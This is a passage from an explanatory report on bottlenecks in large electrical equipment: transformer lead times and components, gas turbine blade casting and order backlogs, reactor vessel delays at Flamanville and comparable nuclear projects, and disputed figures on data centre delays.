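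The purchase gives GE Vernova more control over its supply but does not itself increase bushing production. New capacity requires investments such as Trench's recently opened plant in Charlotte, North Carolina. MarineLink's *Trench Group to Be Acquired by GE Vernova* reports that the plant should begin making equipment for 765,000-volt lines in late 2027. Any rival that buys parts from Trench would then depend on a competitor for them.

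Tap changers are another specialised part. They adjust the number of winding turns in use to hold the transformer's output voltage steady as demand rises and falls. In large units, the tap changer often has to switch while current flows, many thousands of times over several decades, and only a few companies have a long record of making such switches. CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for electrical manufacturers, says component suppliers throughout the industry are under strain.

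Factories also lack trained workers. NIAC attributes this to the length of training, the working conditions and the rural location of some plants. An experienced winder can spot a fault before more copper and paper cover it, a skill that new staff take time to learn.

Relieving one shortage may only expose another. Suppose a factory has enough winders for 60 transformers a year but can test only 40. Hiring more winders would not raise output until the factory built another test bay. If it had bushings for only 45 transformers, the new bay would add only five a year.

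### How long buyers wait

In the second quarter of 2025, American lead times averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for generator step-up units (often given as 144 in press reports), according to a Wood Mackenzie survey. Both had fallen from the previous quarter, when they were 138 and 148 weeks. According to the firm's earlier figures, in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, lead times had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024.

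Lead times reported in 2026 look longer. Andreas Schierenbeck, Hitachi Energy's chief executive, told S&P Global in January that customers waited up to 40 months for large units. In May, pv magazine reported the consultancy PwC's estimate of up to four years. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* says an order can take more than three years.

| Period | Lead time | What the figure measures | Source |
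|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 to 16 months | averages for American and foreign makers | U.S. Department of Energy |
| Before the pandemic | 30 to 60 weeks | range by size and design | POWER |
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | average | Wood Mackenzie |
| 2024 | 120 weeks | average | Wood Mackenzie |
| 2024 | 80 to 210 weeks | range for large units | NIAC |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks | average, power transformers | Wood Mackenzie |
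| Second quarter of 2025 | 143 weeks | average, generator step-up units | Wood Mackenzie |
| January 2026 | up to 40 months | longest waits at Hitachi Energy | S&P Global |
| May 2026 | up to 4 years | longest waits for high-capacity units | pv magazine |

The figures from 2026 are maximums, so they don't show that the average wait has grown. The longest waits had reached 210 weeks, or four years, by 2024, when one American factory was quoting five years. Wood Mackenzie groups transformers by type instead of voltage or size, so its 128-week average for power transformers may include many units below 100 MVA. Buyers of the largest units could be waiting longer.

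Some people in the trade deny there is a shortage. Patrick Tarver, a broker quoted in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class in 12 to 14 months. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver earns a 12 to 15% commission on his sales, and POWER notes that his claim is hard to check. He also measures lead time from when the customer approves the engineering drawings, while Wood Mackenzie measures it from receipt of the order.

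His claim could still be partly true. A lesser-known factory with free space might well finish a transformer in little more than a year, since the work itself takes about that long. But a utility would have to approve the factory first, which the U.S. Department of Energy says can take several years. The utility may therefore get its transformer no sooner than it would from an approved factory with a long queue.

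### Demand and prices

American demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for power transformers rose by 116%, according to Wood Mackenzie. The firm's *Mind the gap* attributes the increase in step-up units mainly to renewable energy, since each project needs one to connect to the transmission grid.

Solar farms also need more transformer capacity than conventional power stations to supply the same amount of electricity. NIAC gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt conventional station that runs at an average of 90% of its capacity over the year. Producing as much energy from solar panels that average 18% takes 5,000 megawatts of panels, and the transformers have to be large enough for the sunniest hours. Data centres and the replacement of old equipment add to demand. Large transformers in the American grid were about 38 years old on average,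 according to a 2020 government study.

Wood Mackenzie estimates the resulting shortfall by comparing demand with supply: in 2025, demand was 100% higher than supply for step-up transformers and 39% higher for power transformers. Cuthrell, who also relies on Wood Mackenzie, gives deficits of 47% and 30%. The two sets nearly agree if Cuthrell's figures express the gap as a share of demand, because half of demand goes unmet when demand is twice supply.

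Some of this demand may be speculative. pv magazine reports that some firms pay extra for production slots before they have chosen a site.

Prices have risen along with lead times. According to POWER, prices since 2019 have risen 77% for power transformers and 45% for step-up transformers. BloombergNEF found a similar increase of 79% for transformers in the United States, pv magazine reported. Most of the rise seems to have come before 2023. In Wood Mackenzie's index, power transformer prices rose only 15% between January 2023 and 2025, which implies an increase of about 54% between 2019 and January 2023.

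Raw materials explain part of the rise in transformer prices. They made up 57 to 67% of the cost of large transformers sold in the United States between 2008 and 2010. Since the pandemic, electrical steel has almost doubled in price, and copper has at times cost 40% more, according to POWER. But Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on power transformers had increased fourfold. Higher margins are a sign of scarcity and give manufacturers a reason to expand.

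### New factories

Manufacturers have announced nearly $2 billion of investment in North American transformer production since 2023. Much of the money is for the smaller units that serve streets and buildings, so the total overstates the investment in large transformers. The table shows the main projects for power transformers. Most of the entries come from POWER, but the newer figure for Siemens Energy comes from pv magazine and the Goldsboro figure comes from T&D World.

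| Maker and site | Investment | Expected date | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | 2028 | largest American plant for large power transformers |
| Hitachi Energy, Varennes, Quebec | CA$270 million | not given | nearly triples the site's output of large units |
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $421 million, up from $150 million | early 2027 under the original plan | company's first American plant for large units |
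| Prolec GE, Goldsboro, North Carolina | $140 million | jobs added over three years from 2025 | medium-sized power transformers |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | not given | 2026 | 30% more American output |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia | $40 million | not given | 70% more output |

Few of these announcements give the number of transformers a plant will make, and a percentage means little without the starting figure. Hitachi Energy is also expanding in Germany, Sweden, Finland, Spain, Asia and South America. It has set aside $1.5 billion for transformer production worldwide.

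About 80% of the power transformers that Americans buy are imported, so factories abroad matter at least as much as those in the table. Trade policy limits how much they can help. HD Hyundai Electric is adding capacity in South Korea for American customers, but Wood Mackenzie considers that expansion at risk from the 15% tariff that the United States introduced in August 2025. China also has a large transformer industry, but American projects that claim federal tax credits face tighter limits on Chinese equipment and materials. These rules lengthen the wait in the United States without reducing the world's capacity, and countries that accept Chinese transformers have more suppliers.

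The new plants should ease the shortage gradually. Wood Mackenzie expects the American deficit in power transformers to fall from 30% in 2025 to 5% in 2030, according to Cuthrell, and the deficit in step-up units to fall from 47% to 14%, or from more than 700 units to about 140. Part of the improvement would come from weaker demand as the United States phases out tax credits for wind and solar power. A surge in orders from data centres or new factories could delay the improvement.

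Faster expansion would be limited by the lead time for factory equipment. Hitachi Energy's Bruno Melles told pv magazine that he estimated this at two to four years, especially for the advanced systems used to make large power transformers. A manufacturer that ordered these systems in October 2026 would receive them between late 2028 and late 2030. It would then need about another year to install them and build its first transformers. A customer who ordered a transformer on the same day and waited the average 128 weeks would receive it in spring 2029, probably before the new line had delivered anything.

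A manufacturer can avoid some of this delay by adding shifts, or by extending a plant that already has cranes, test halls and experienced winders. It could also order machines before it has customers for the extra output, but companies that have had empty factories are reluctant to risk this. Schierenbeck told S&P Global that Hitachi Energy invests only where its backlog or long-term agreements already secure demand for the output. The two to four years therefore start only after customers commit and the company orders the machines.

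## What limits the output of heavy gas turbines?

Three companies build most of the world's heavy gas turbines, and in 2026 they were taking reservations four or five years ahead. They can raise their own output fairly quickly by adding machine tools to existing factories. But they also need more castings and forgings from outside suppliers, especially the blades and vanes that sit in the hottest gas, which few foundries can make.

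### How a heavy gas turbine works

A gas turbine has a compressor at the front, a combustor in the middle and the turbine itself at the back. The compressor squeezes air to around 20 times normal pressure, and the combustor burns natural gas in this compressed air. The hot gas expands through several rows of blades and pushes them round. Fixed vanes between the rows steer the gas onto the next row of blades. The blades turn a shaft that drives the generator and the compressor. The compressor uses about half of the turbine's power.

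Heavy-duty gas turbines are built for power stations, where weight hardly matters. The largest weigh more than 400 tonnes. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, are much lighter and usually produce tens of megawatts each.

Many power stations also use the hot exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, an arrangement called combined cycle. The best of these stations turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 40% for a large gas turbine alone, so they burn about a third less fuel for the same output.

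Hotter gas makes the turbine more efficient, so designers have raised the gas temperature to about 1,600°C in the newest models. The nickel alloys in the blades melt at roughly 1,350°C. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow passages inside them and leaves through small holes, forming a protective film over the surface. A ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat.

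The blades also have to withstand an enormous pull as they spin:

force = mass × (angular speed)² × radius

On a 50-hertz grid, the rotor of a large turbine turns 50 times a second. At that speed, a 10-kilogram blade 1.2 metres from the centre (illustrative figures) pulls outwards with a force equal to the weight of about 120 tonnes. Hot metal under a steady load like this slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. A blade that runs 10 to 20°C hotter than planned may last only half as long.

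### Why three companies dominate

The three companies are GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Ansaldo Energia in Italy and Doosan in South Korea also make large turbines, but in smaller numbers. Mark Nelson, an energy consultant, told Fortune that only a few companies in the world can make the most efficient models.

A new maker would need to predict the gas flow, cooling and stresses very accurately, and then show that its machine lasts. Established makers have large fleets to learn from. GE Vernova (2026) reports that its biggest turbines, the HA class, had run for a total of four million hours by July 2026, nearly ten years after their launch. Lenders and insurers tend to be wary of a machine without such a record, because a power station earns nothing while its turbine is broken.

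The fleet also brings in money for decades. Services account for about half of GE Vernova's total backlog, which includes wind and grid equipment as well as turbines. A newcomer would have to pay for development without this income.

The industry once had more large makers. Siemens bought Westinghouse's turbine business in 1998. GE took over most of Alstom's in 2015, after the long slump that followed the turbine boom of around 2000.

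### Rotor forgings

The blades fit into slots around the edges of heavy metal discs. In most designs, long bolts clamp the discs together to form the rotor. Each disc starts as a forging and must be sound throughout, because a disc that bursts at full speed can destroy the machine. Forges therefore inspect and test discs much as they do reactor parts.

Most discs are steel, but some makers use nickel alloys in the hottest part of the rotor. These alloys stay strong when hot, so the press needs more force to forge them, and the metal can crack if it cools too far between strokes. A combined-cycle station also needs large forged shafts for its generator and steam turbine.

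Turbine discs are far smaller than the rings of a reactor vessel, so more forges can make them. But a works that makes both, such as Muroran, may have to divide its furnaces, machine tools and inspectors between them.

### Casting a single-crystal blade

Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals. At high temperatures it tends to creep and crack along the boundaries between them, particularly those that lie across the direction in which the metal is pulled. Foundries can remove these crosswise boundaries by making all the crystals run along the length of the blade. They can also grow the whole blade as one crystal, which leaves no boundaries. Single-crystal blades are common in the first rows of the most advanced heavy turbines.

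The foundry first moulds a ceramic core in the shape of the blade's internal cooling passages and hardens it in a kiln. Parts of the core may be only a millimetre or two thick. Workers place the core in a metal die and inject hot wax around it to make a wax copy of the blade with the core inside.

They then dip the wax copy in liquid ceramic, coat it with ceramic grains and let it dry. They repeat this until the shell is thick enough to hold molten metal, which can take several days because each layer has to dry. Steam melts out the wax, leaving a mould with a blade-shaped gap between the shell and the core, and a furnace hardens the shell. This method, called investment casting, uses up one wax copy and one mould for every blade.

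The foundry pours the metal in a vacuum because the alloy contains aluminium and other elements that react with air. The mould stands on a water-cooled copper plate inside a hot furnace. The metal freezes first where it touches the plate, and many crystals grow upwards from there into a narrow spiral channel that lets only one through. That crystal grows into the blade as the furnace slowly lowers the mould into a cooler zone, a process called directional solidification.

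The time this takes depends on the length of the blade:

solidification time = length ÷ withdrawal speed

At a plausible speed of three millimetres a minute, for example, a 10-centimetre blade takes just over half an hour and a 40-centimetre blade takes more than two hours. Large blades may need a lower speed because they lose heat more slowly. Fewer of them fit into the furnace at once.

After the casting cools, workers break off the shell and dissolve the core in a hot caustic solution. A long heat treatment evens out the alloy and strengthens it. Inspectors use X-rays to look for pores and leftover core, and to check that the crystal points in the right direction. They etch the surface to reveal unwanted crystals, and they measure wall thickness with ultrasound. Other workers, often at a different company, grind the root that fits into the disc, drill the cooling holes and apply the coatings.

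### Yield and know-how

A blade can fail at almost any of these steps. The core may crack or shift when wax or metal flows around it, which leaves one wall too thin. A second crystal may start to grow at a corner. Enriched liquid can rise through the half-frozen alloy, as it does in large steel ingots, and leave a chain of small, misaligned crystals. This defect, called a freckle, is more common in bigger castings.

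Yield is the share of castings that pass inspection. If the process has several steps and the failures are independent, the yields multiply:

overall yield = yield of step 1 × yield of step 2 × …

Suppose making a blade takes ten steps. An experienced foundry that gets 97% of its blades through each step finishes with 74 good blades out of every 100, while a newcomer that manages 90% finishes with only 35. The newcomer would need about twice as many cores, moulds and furnace hours per good blade, and would probably lose money at the established firm's prices.

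Raising yield also adds capacity. A foundry that improved its yield from 95% to 97% at every step would raise its output by about 23% without buying another furnace. This may be quicker than building a new foundry, but it depends on knowing why blades fail. A small change in the core, the channels for the metal or the withdrawal speed can fix one defect and cause another, and foundries learn much of this by casting similar parts for years. Scrap rates are trade secrets, so outsiders can't easily tell how much yields could still improve.

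The turbine maker also has to approve a new foundry's parts, and may run trial castings in an engine first. It usually approves each part separately, so a foundry approved to make a third-row vane still needs approval to make first-row blades.

### Four casting firms and their other customers

Four Western firms make most of the hot-section castings that turbine makers buy: Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. Foundries in Asia, including several in China, also cast turbine parts, but they must pass the same approvals, and some Western buyers may avoid Chinese suppliers.

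The four firms also make blades and vanes for jet engines. An aircraft blade often weighs a few hundred grams, while one for the first row of a heavy turbine can weigh several kilograms. The two may need different furnaces and moulds, but they need the same alloys, engineers and inspectors. A foundry that buys more furnaces therefore has to choose which market they will serve. Airlines need spare blades whether or not anyone is building power stations, which makes aircraft work the safer choice in some years. Sales of aeroderivative turbines add to the competition for foundry capacity because their parts are so similar to those of jet engines.

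Turbines already running also need castings. Heat and vibration wear out the hot section, so owners regularly shut turbines down to repair or replace blades and vanes. Scott Strazik, chief executive of GE Vernova, told investors in July 2026 that the company's HA turbines have a major outage every four years. The company had 130 of them running, and 325 either in service or under contract. If they ran steadily, the 130 would have about 33 major outages a year, and all 325 would have about 81.

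How many castings this would take depends on how many parts the company can repair. If each outage used up a quarter of a full set of blades and vanes (a made-up figure for illustration), 81 outages would need about as many castings as 20 new turbines. GE Vernova expects these outages to take up some of its new production capacity by the mid-2030s. For now, though, making new equipment could sometimes take priority over upgrades to older turbines, Strazik said in December, according to the investor news service MarketBeat.

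### The order books in 2026

GE Vernova's new gas turbine contracts grew quickly in 2025, from 8 GW in the first quarter to 9 GW in the second and 12 GW in the third. In December, the company expected the fourth-quarter total to be in the low 20s. It reported in April that it had signed another 21 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and it signed 20 GW in the second.

New contracts then slowed to about 11 GW in the third quarter, based on the nine-month total of 52 GW in ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, a Russian summary of the October results. The slowdown may be brief, because the company expected 15 to 20 GW in the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. Strazik has said the timing of orders is uneven and depends on how far ahead customers are willing to commit.

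The table shows the order books of all three makers. GE Vernova gave investors its split for the end of 2025 at a conference in March 2026, and its figures for March and June 2026 on its July call. Zonebourse reported the September total and Reuters the plan for 2027. S&P Global reported Siemens Energy's March figure and the company's forecast for September, and Jaffe gave the summer figures for Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi.

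| Maker | Date | Firm orders (GW) | Slot reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | end of 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| GE Vernova | end of March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| GE Vernova | end of June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| GE Vernova | end of September 2026 | not given | not given | 122 |
| GE Vernova | end of 2027, planned | about 90 | about 60 | at least 150 |
| Siemens Energy | end of March 2026 | about 60 | not given | not given |
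| Siemens Energy | summer 2026 | 69 | not given | not given |
| Siemens Energy | end of September 2026, forecast | not given | not given | 90 to 100 |
| Mitsubishi, large turbines only | summer 2026 | 35 | not given | not given |

Counting only firm orders, Siemens Energy was ahead of GE Vernova in the summer, but the two companies may distinguish orders from reservations differently. Strazik said GE Vernova counts a project as an order only when it has a firm schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. Customers with reservations may not have settled these yet.

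Most reservations seem to become orders within a year or so. GE Vernova said in March that this took 6 to 18 months, and Siemens Energy aims for an average of 6 to 12 months. About 80% of GE Vernova's capacity under contract is for utilities and other traditional customers, and 20% is for data centres.

One large contract shows the risk in these totals. GE Vernova has agreed to supply just under 8 GW of equipment to the Japanese investment company SoftBank for a single power station and data centre site in Ohio. In November 2026 SoftBank recorded a charge of $3.7 billion after changing its procurement plans for several data centre projects, including this one, according to Reuters. GE Vernova had already collected more than half of the contract's value in cash, and Strazik said the project was going ahead. Cancellation would shorten GE Vernova's queue by less than four months at the output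 it plans for 2029.

Siemens Energy's order backlog grew from about 60 GW to 69 GW in a quarter when it booked 15 GW of new orders, so it probably delivered about 6 GW of turbines. At that pace, it would deliver 24 GW a year and clear the backlog in just under three years. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures for one quarter, but it fits the lead times of three years or more that the company gave in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). S&P Global reported that the company had no free slots until fiscal 2028 and that those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

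Siemens Energy reported in November that orders at its gas turbine and services division had risen 45.9% to €32.8 billion in the year to September, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*, a Turkish stock market report. The company's total backlog reached €164 billion, but this includes grid equipment, wind turbines and services. dpa's *Energietechnik* reported that the company will start changing its name to Omterra in January 2027, so later order books will appear under that name.

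### How long is the queue?

GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, which would take 5.8 years to make at a constant 20 GW a year. But the company plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The next table assumes 27 GW in 2029, halfway between the two, and 30 GW a year after 2030.

| Period | Output (GW) | Left of the 116 GW at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 106 |
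| 2027 | 20 | 86 |
| 2028 | 24 | 62 |
| 2029 | 27 | 35 |
| 2030 | 30 | 5 |
| Early 2031 | 5 | 0 |

The planned expansion therefore clears the queue in about 4.7 years, more than a year sooner than constant output would. The 53 GW of firm orders would be finished by the end of 2028. If customers dropped a quarter of their reservations, the remaining 100 GW would take until about August 2030. If output stopped rising at 24 GW a year, the full 116 GW would take until about August 2031.

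These dates assume that the company fills its slots in order, but customers often choose a later slot to suit their project. In July GE Vernova expected to be only "mostly" sold out through 2030 by the end of the year, and to have sold more than half of its slots for 2031. A new buyer might therefore find an open slot before the end of the queue. A heavy turbine may need another 18 months of work on site after it leaves the factory.

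The queue has grown longer since July. With 122 GW under contract at the end of September, the same schedule runs until about July 2031. In three months, new contracts moved the end of the queue back by more than four months. The nine-month total also implies that GE Vernova delivered about 5 GW in the third quarter, as it had planned, although rounding could make this estimate wrong by about 1 GW.

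The company's plans for 2027 would lengthen the wait again. If it has 150 GW under contract at the end of that year, delivering everything would take 5.3 years, until about April 2033. Strazik similarly said that 150 GW would mean being sold out through 2032, according to MarketBeat. A 50% increase in output is therefore not enough to shorten the queue if customers keep ordering at the expected rate.

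### Prices

Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, estimated in July that GE Vernova was charging about $790 per kilowatt for heavy-duty turbines, Utility Dive reported. At that price, a 400-megawatt turbine would cost about $316 million. He estimated $950 per kilowatt for combined-cycle equipment with an HA turbine and $1,800 per kilowatt for aeroderivatives.

Published price increases differ widely because they measure different things. GE Vernova said orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those in the last quarter of 2025. ServerNews reported that the average price per kilowatt for 2026 would be almost 50% above the 2025 level. Part of this increase comes from customers ordering more aeroderivatives and more of the other equipment for combined-cycle stations. MarketBeat puts the increase for comparable equipment at 10 to 20% since the end of 2025.

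Lack of money is not limiting GE Vernova's expansion, because prices have risen and customers pay early. The company says customers' down payments cover the whole cost of the expansion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment across all its businesses and returned about $4 billion to shareholders.

### Expanding inside existing factories

GE Vernova is adding machine tools to its existing factories, including its main gas turbine works in Greenville, South Carolina, rather than building a new turbine factory. By July 2026 it had installed 325 new machines in its gas turbine factories and expected to reach about 400 by the end of the year. It has also rearranged production to free floor space, and in July it bought Robotech Automation, a small engineering firm, to help it use more robots.

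These changes support GE Vernova's increase in output from about 3 GW a quarter to 5 GW. The company began hiring workers for the increase about a year in advance and trained them beside experienced staff. The new workers produced relatively little at first, so the company paid for their labour well before it had more turbines to sell.

According to MarketBeat, Strazik said in December that new machines typically need 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output. MarketBeat's report is an automated news alert, so the figure is less certain than one from a company transcript, but other numbers in it match Reuters' account of the same event. The report also says that about 80% of the equipment needed to make 30 GW a year will be in place by the end of 2027. Those machines should be working at full pace by the end of 2028, more than a year before the company expects to reach 30 GW a year.

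The remaining 20% of the machines could explain part of this gap, but castings and forgings probably explain much of it. Strazik told investors in July that GE Vernova could see enough parts arriving in 2027 to make 24 GW in 2028. For 30 GW, it had secured "significant supply chain capacity" but was still trying to get more. Foundries and forges have to raise their output about a year before GE Vernova's factories can raise theirs.

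Going from 20 GW in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030 means growth of about 11% a year. Sutton said "the jury's out" on whether the company would manage it. He also thought Strazik's caution about orders for 2032 might be a sign of weakening demand. By December, however, the company was already selling slots for 2032, and Strazik said that 30 GW was not an upper limit.

Mitsubishi is also modernising its gas turbine production, according to ServerNews, and S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy is adding capacity. A Siemens Energy executive still described the market as limited by supply, not demand. All three makers will need more hot-section castings at about the same time, so a foundry that supplies more blades to one may have fewer for the others until it finishes expanding.

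## Do large projects actually wait for these components?

Some large projects do wait for these components, but a long lead time doesn't always cause a long delay. At recent nuclear projects in Europe and the United States, the reactor vessel usually arrived well before the builders were ready to install it. Late equipment has held up some data centres, but permits and gas pipelines can delay a project for longer. How long a project waits for equipment depends largely on how early the developer orders it.

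### Faulty steel at Flamanville

The French utility EDF began building Flamanville 3, an EPR on the Normandy coast, in December 2007. Its reactor vessel has a domed bottom, welded to the rings above it, and a removable domed lid called the closure head. Japan Steel Works supplied the pressure vessels for the first two EPRs, according to the World Nuclear Association, but *Précisions techniques sur les anomalies de fabrication de la cuve de l'EPR* (2015) names Creusot Forge as the maker of both domes at Flamanville. Creusot made each dome by flattening an ingot and pressing it into shape. The steel is 23.2 centimetres thick in the lid and 14.7 centimetres thick in the bottom.

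At the end of 2014, the supplier Areva NP reported that both domes contained too much carbon in places because of segregation in the ingots. This could make the steel less able to stop cracks from spreading. UARGA (2018), an account from the industry's side, reports up to 0.32% carbon, compared with 0.18% overall in the vessel steel in Pickering's thesis.

By then the vessel had been in place for almost a year. EDF could replace the lid, but rejecting the bottom would probably have meant taking out the whole vessel, which might have added years to the project.

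The French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, accepted the vessel in October 2017 on condition that EDF carried out special checks during operation (ASN, 2017). ASN explained in its annual report that tests had shown the steel could resist sudden fracture under the expected loads, even with the worst flaw considered. The formal authorisation came a year later and also required tests of how the carbon-rich steel ages when hot.

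ASN, the French nuclear regulator, allowed Flamanville 3 to use its closure head only until the end of 2024 because nobody had shown that the special checks could be done on it. It chose that date because a new head would take about seven years to make, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says Flamanville 3 is safe to start*.

The reactor first supplied the grid at the end of 2024, 12 years late. EDF had moved the planned start from 2012 to 2017 before Areva NP reported the carbon problem. When ASN authorised the vessel in October 2018, the planned start was autumn 2019. The schedule slipped by about two years during the investigation and by another five after the authorisation. The vessel may have caused some or all of the two-year slip, but it can't explain most of the 12-year delay.

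ASN lists several other problems in its report for 2023. In 2008 it told EDF to stop pouring concrete for important structures, and in 2011 it did so again for the inner containment building. In 2019 it concluded that EDF should repair faulty welds on the main steam lines before starting the reactor. Many welds elsewhere in the steam system also needed repair. ASN doesn't say how many months each problem added, but the weld repairs came after the decision on the vessel. In December 2022, EDF postponed fuel loading again, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, according to its *Universal Registration Document 2022*.

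These delays also made the deadline for the closure head less important. ASN (2023) let EDF keep the old head until the first refuelling outage because, with the late start, it would still be used less than ASN had expected in 2018. The new head was due in late summer 2024, only a few months after EDF loaded the fuel that May. Even if ASN had banned the old head, waiting for the new one might have delayed the reactor by months rather than years.

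EDF scheduled the replacement of the Flamanville EPR's reactor vessel head for a 350-day shutdown starting on 26 September 2026, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*. French rules required a full inspection by November anyway. Similar inspections at the Chooz and Civaux plants take 190 to 200 days, and an EDF manager attributed the extra time at Flamanville to the number of checks. The new head therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the shutdown's length.

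### Reactor vessels that arrived early

The table compares Flamanville with three other recent projects. Construction dates refer to the first concrete for the reactor building.

| Reactor | First concrete | Vessel on site | Vessel installed | First power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | August 2005 | January 2009 | June 2010 | March 2022 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | October 2013 | January 2014 | December 2024 |
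| Vogtle 3, United States | March 2013 | 2013 | November 2016 | 2023 |
| Hinkley Point C 1, England | December 2018 | February 2023 | December 2024 | forecast for around 2030 |

The reactor vessel waited 17 months for installation at Olkiluoto, 22 months at Hinkley Point and about three years at Vogtle. Some storage is normal, since builders don't want a crane and crew idle because a ship is late. But these waits are long, and each project had at least five years of work left after installing the vessel.

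Late and defective prefabricated modules held up early construction work at Vogtle, even though making them required no giant press. They came from a factory in Louisiana that Westinghouse and its partner Shaw had set up to make modules for AP1000 reactors.

The four projects installed their vessels between three and a half and six years after first concrete. Making a vessel takes two to three years, so a utility that ordered at first concrete could have waited at least a few months in the forge's queue without delaying the project. Most utilities order well before that. But these projects were slow, and a builder ready for the vessel two years after first concrete would have to order it before construction began, even if the forge had no queue.

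### Are half of planned data centres late?

Many reports attribute delays to data centres and the power stations that supply them to electrical equipment. In May 2026 pv magazine reported that transformer lead times were determining the schedules of power projects across the United States. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, listed local opposition and shortages of equipment and skilled labour as obstacles.

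The most widely repeated figure, that half of the data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, comes from a February 2026 forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, counted about 140 large projects worldwide, totalling at least 16 GW, that were due to open that year. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

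Wang also looked at 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects moved their opening dates. From this record, she judged, without using a formula, that 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity could be late. The share would be 69% (11 of 16 GW) if every project without visible construction missed the year, and closer to a third if 2026 repeated 2025.

Wang's forecast was about delays. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reported that her firm had recorded only nine cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that capacity additions had reached a record in 2025 and were on course for another in 2026.

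The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace the popular version to a 1 April Bloomberg article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures, with 5 GW of about 12 GW under construction. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* then said in its headline that nearly half of American data centres planned for 2026 were "canceled or delayed". A later article by the lifting and transport company ProLift, *Tech companies need more data centers*, applied the global total of 16 GW to the United States alone and described the delays as already happening.

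Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reject the figure. They say the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction, and that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over six months, their own forecast for year-end capacity in North America changed by about 1% for data centres that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent.

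SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, so it has a reason to criticise Sightline. Sightline compares progress with the dates developers announced, while SemiAnalysis compares it with its own, more cautious estimates. If a project announced for 2026 opens in 2028, as SemiAnalysis always expected, Sightline counts it as late and SemiAnalysis counts it as on time.

Neither approach shows how many projects are waiting for a transformer or turbine. Sightline attributes delays to a mixture of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, and a quarter of the 140 projects hadn't disclosed where their power would come from. Some planned projects are speculative. When the American utility Exelon began to require financial guarantees, the data centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. Developers who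 won't provide a guarantee probably haven't ordered transformers either.

### What held up individual projects

Individual projects give better evidence about causes. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a data centre for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Installing and testing the cooling and electrical equipment also took longer than expected, and the building took 10 or 11 months, which was still fast for the industry. Late deliveries therefore explain about a third of the overrun, and work on site explains the rest.

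A much larger project in New Mexico faced a possible turbine shortage and then a worse problem, a delay in its air permits. Oracle and the developer STACK planned to power the campus, known as Project Jupiter, with on-site gas turbines. One permit application listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026 the state postponed its permit decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on 27 April and applied to use fuel cells instead.

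The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, a problem that having the turbines ready would not have solved. On 20 March the state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route. Oracle expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power to 2029. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Oracle later issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to limit its liability for events outside its control.

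Equipment could become a larger constraint. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* estimates that disruptions to key components could, by 2030, reduce the capacity available from grid-connected systems by 7 to 31%. The range comes from scenarios for new disruptions, so it doesn't measure how much capacity is late today.

### After the turbine arrives

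A heavy turbine can need 18 months of work on site, compared with about six for an aeroderivative, according to GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026). The company expects the heavy turbines it ships in 2030 and 2031 to start up in 2032 and 2033.

Some customers use aeroderivatives as a first source of power while they wait for larger machines. In Strazik's example, the heavy turbine ships 24 months after the aeroderivative. The aeroderivative also takes a year less to install, so the customer gets power from it three years earlier.

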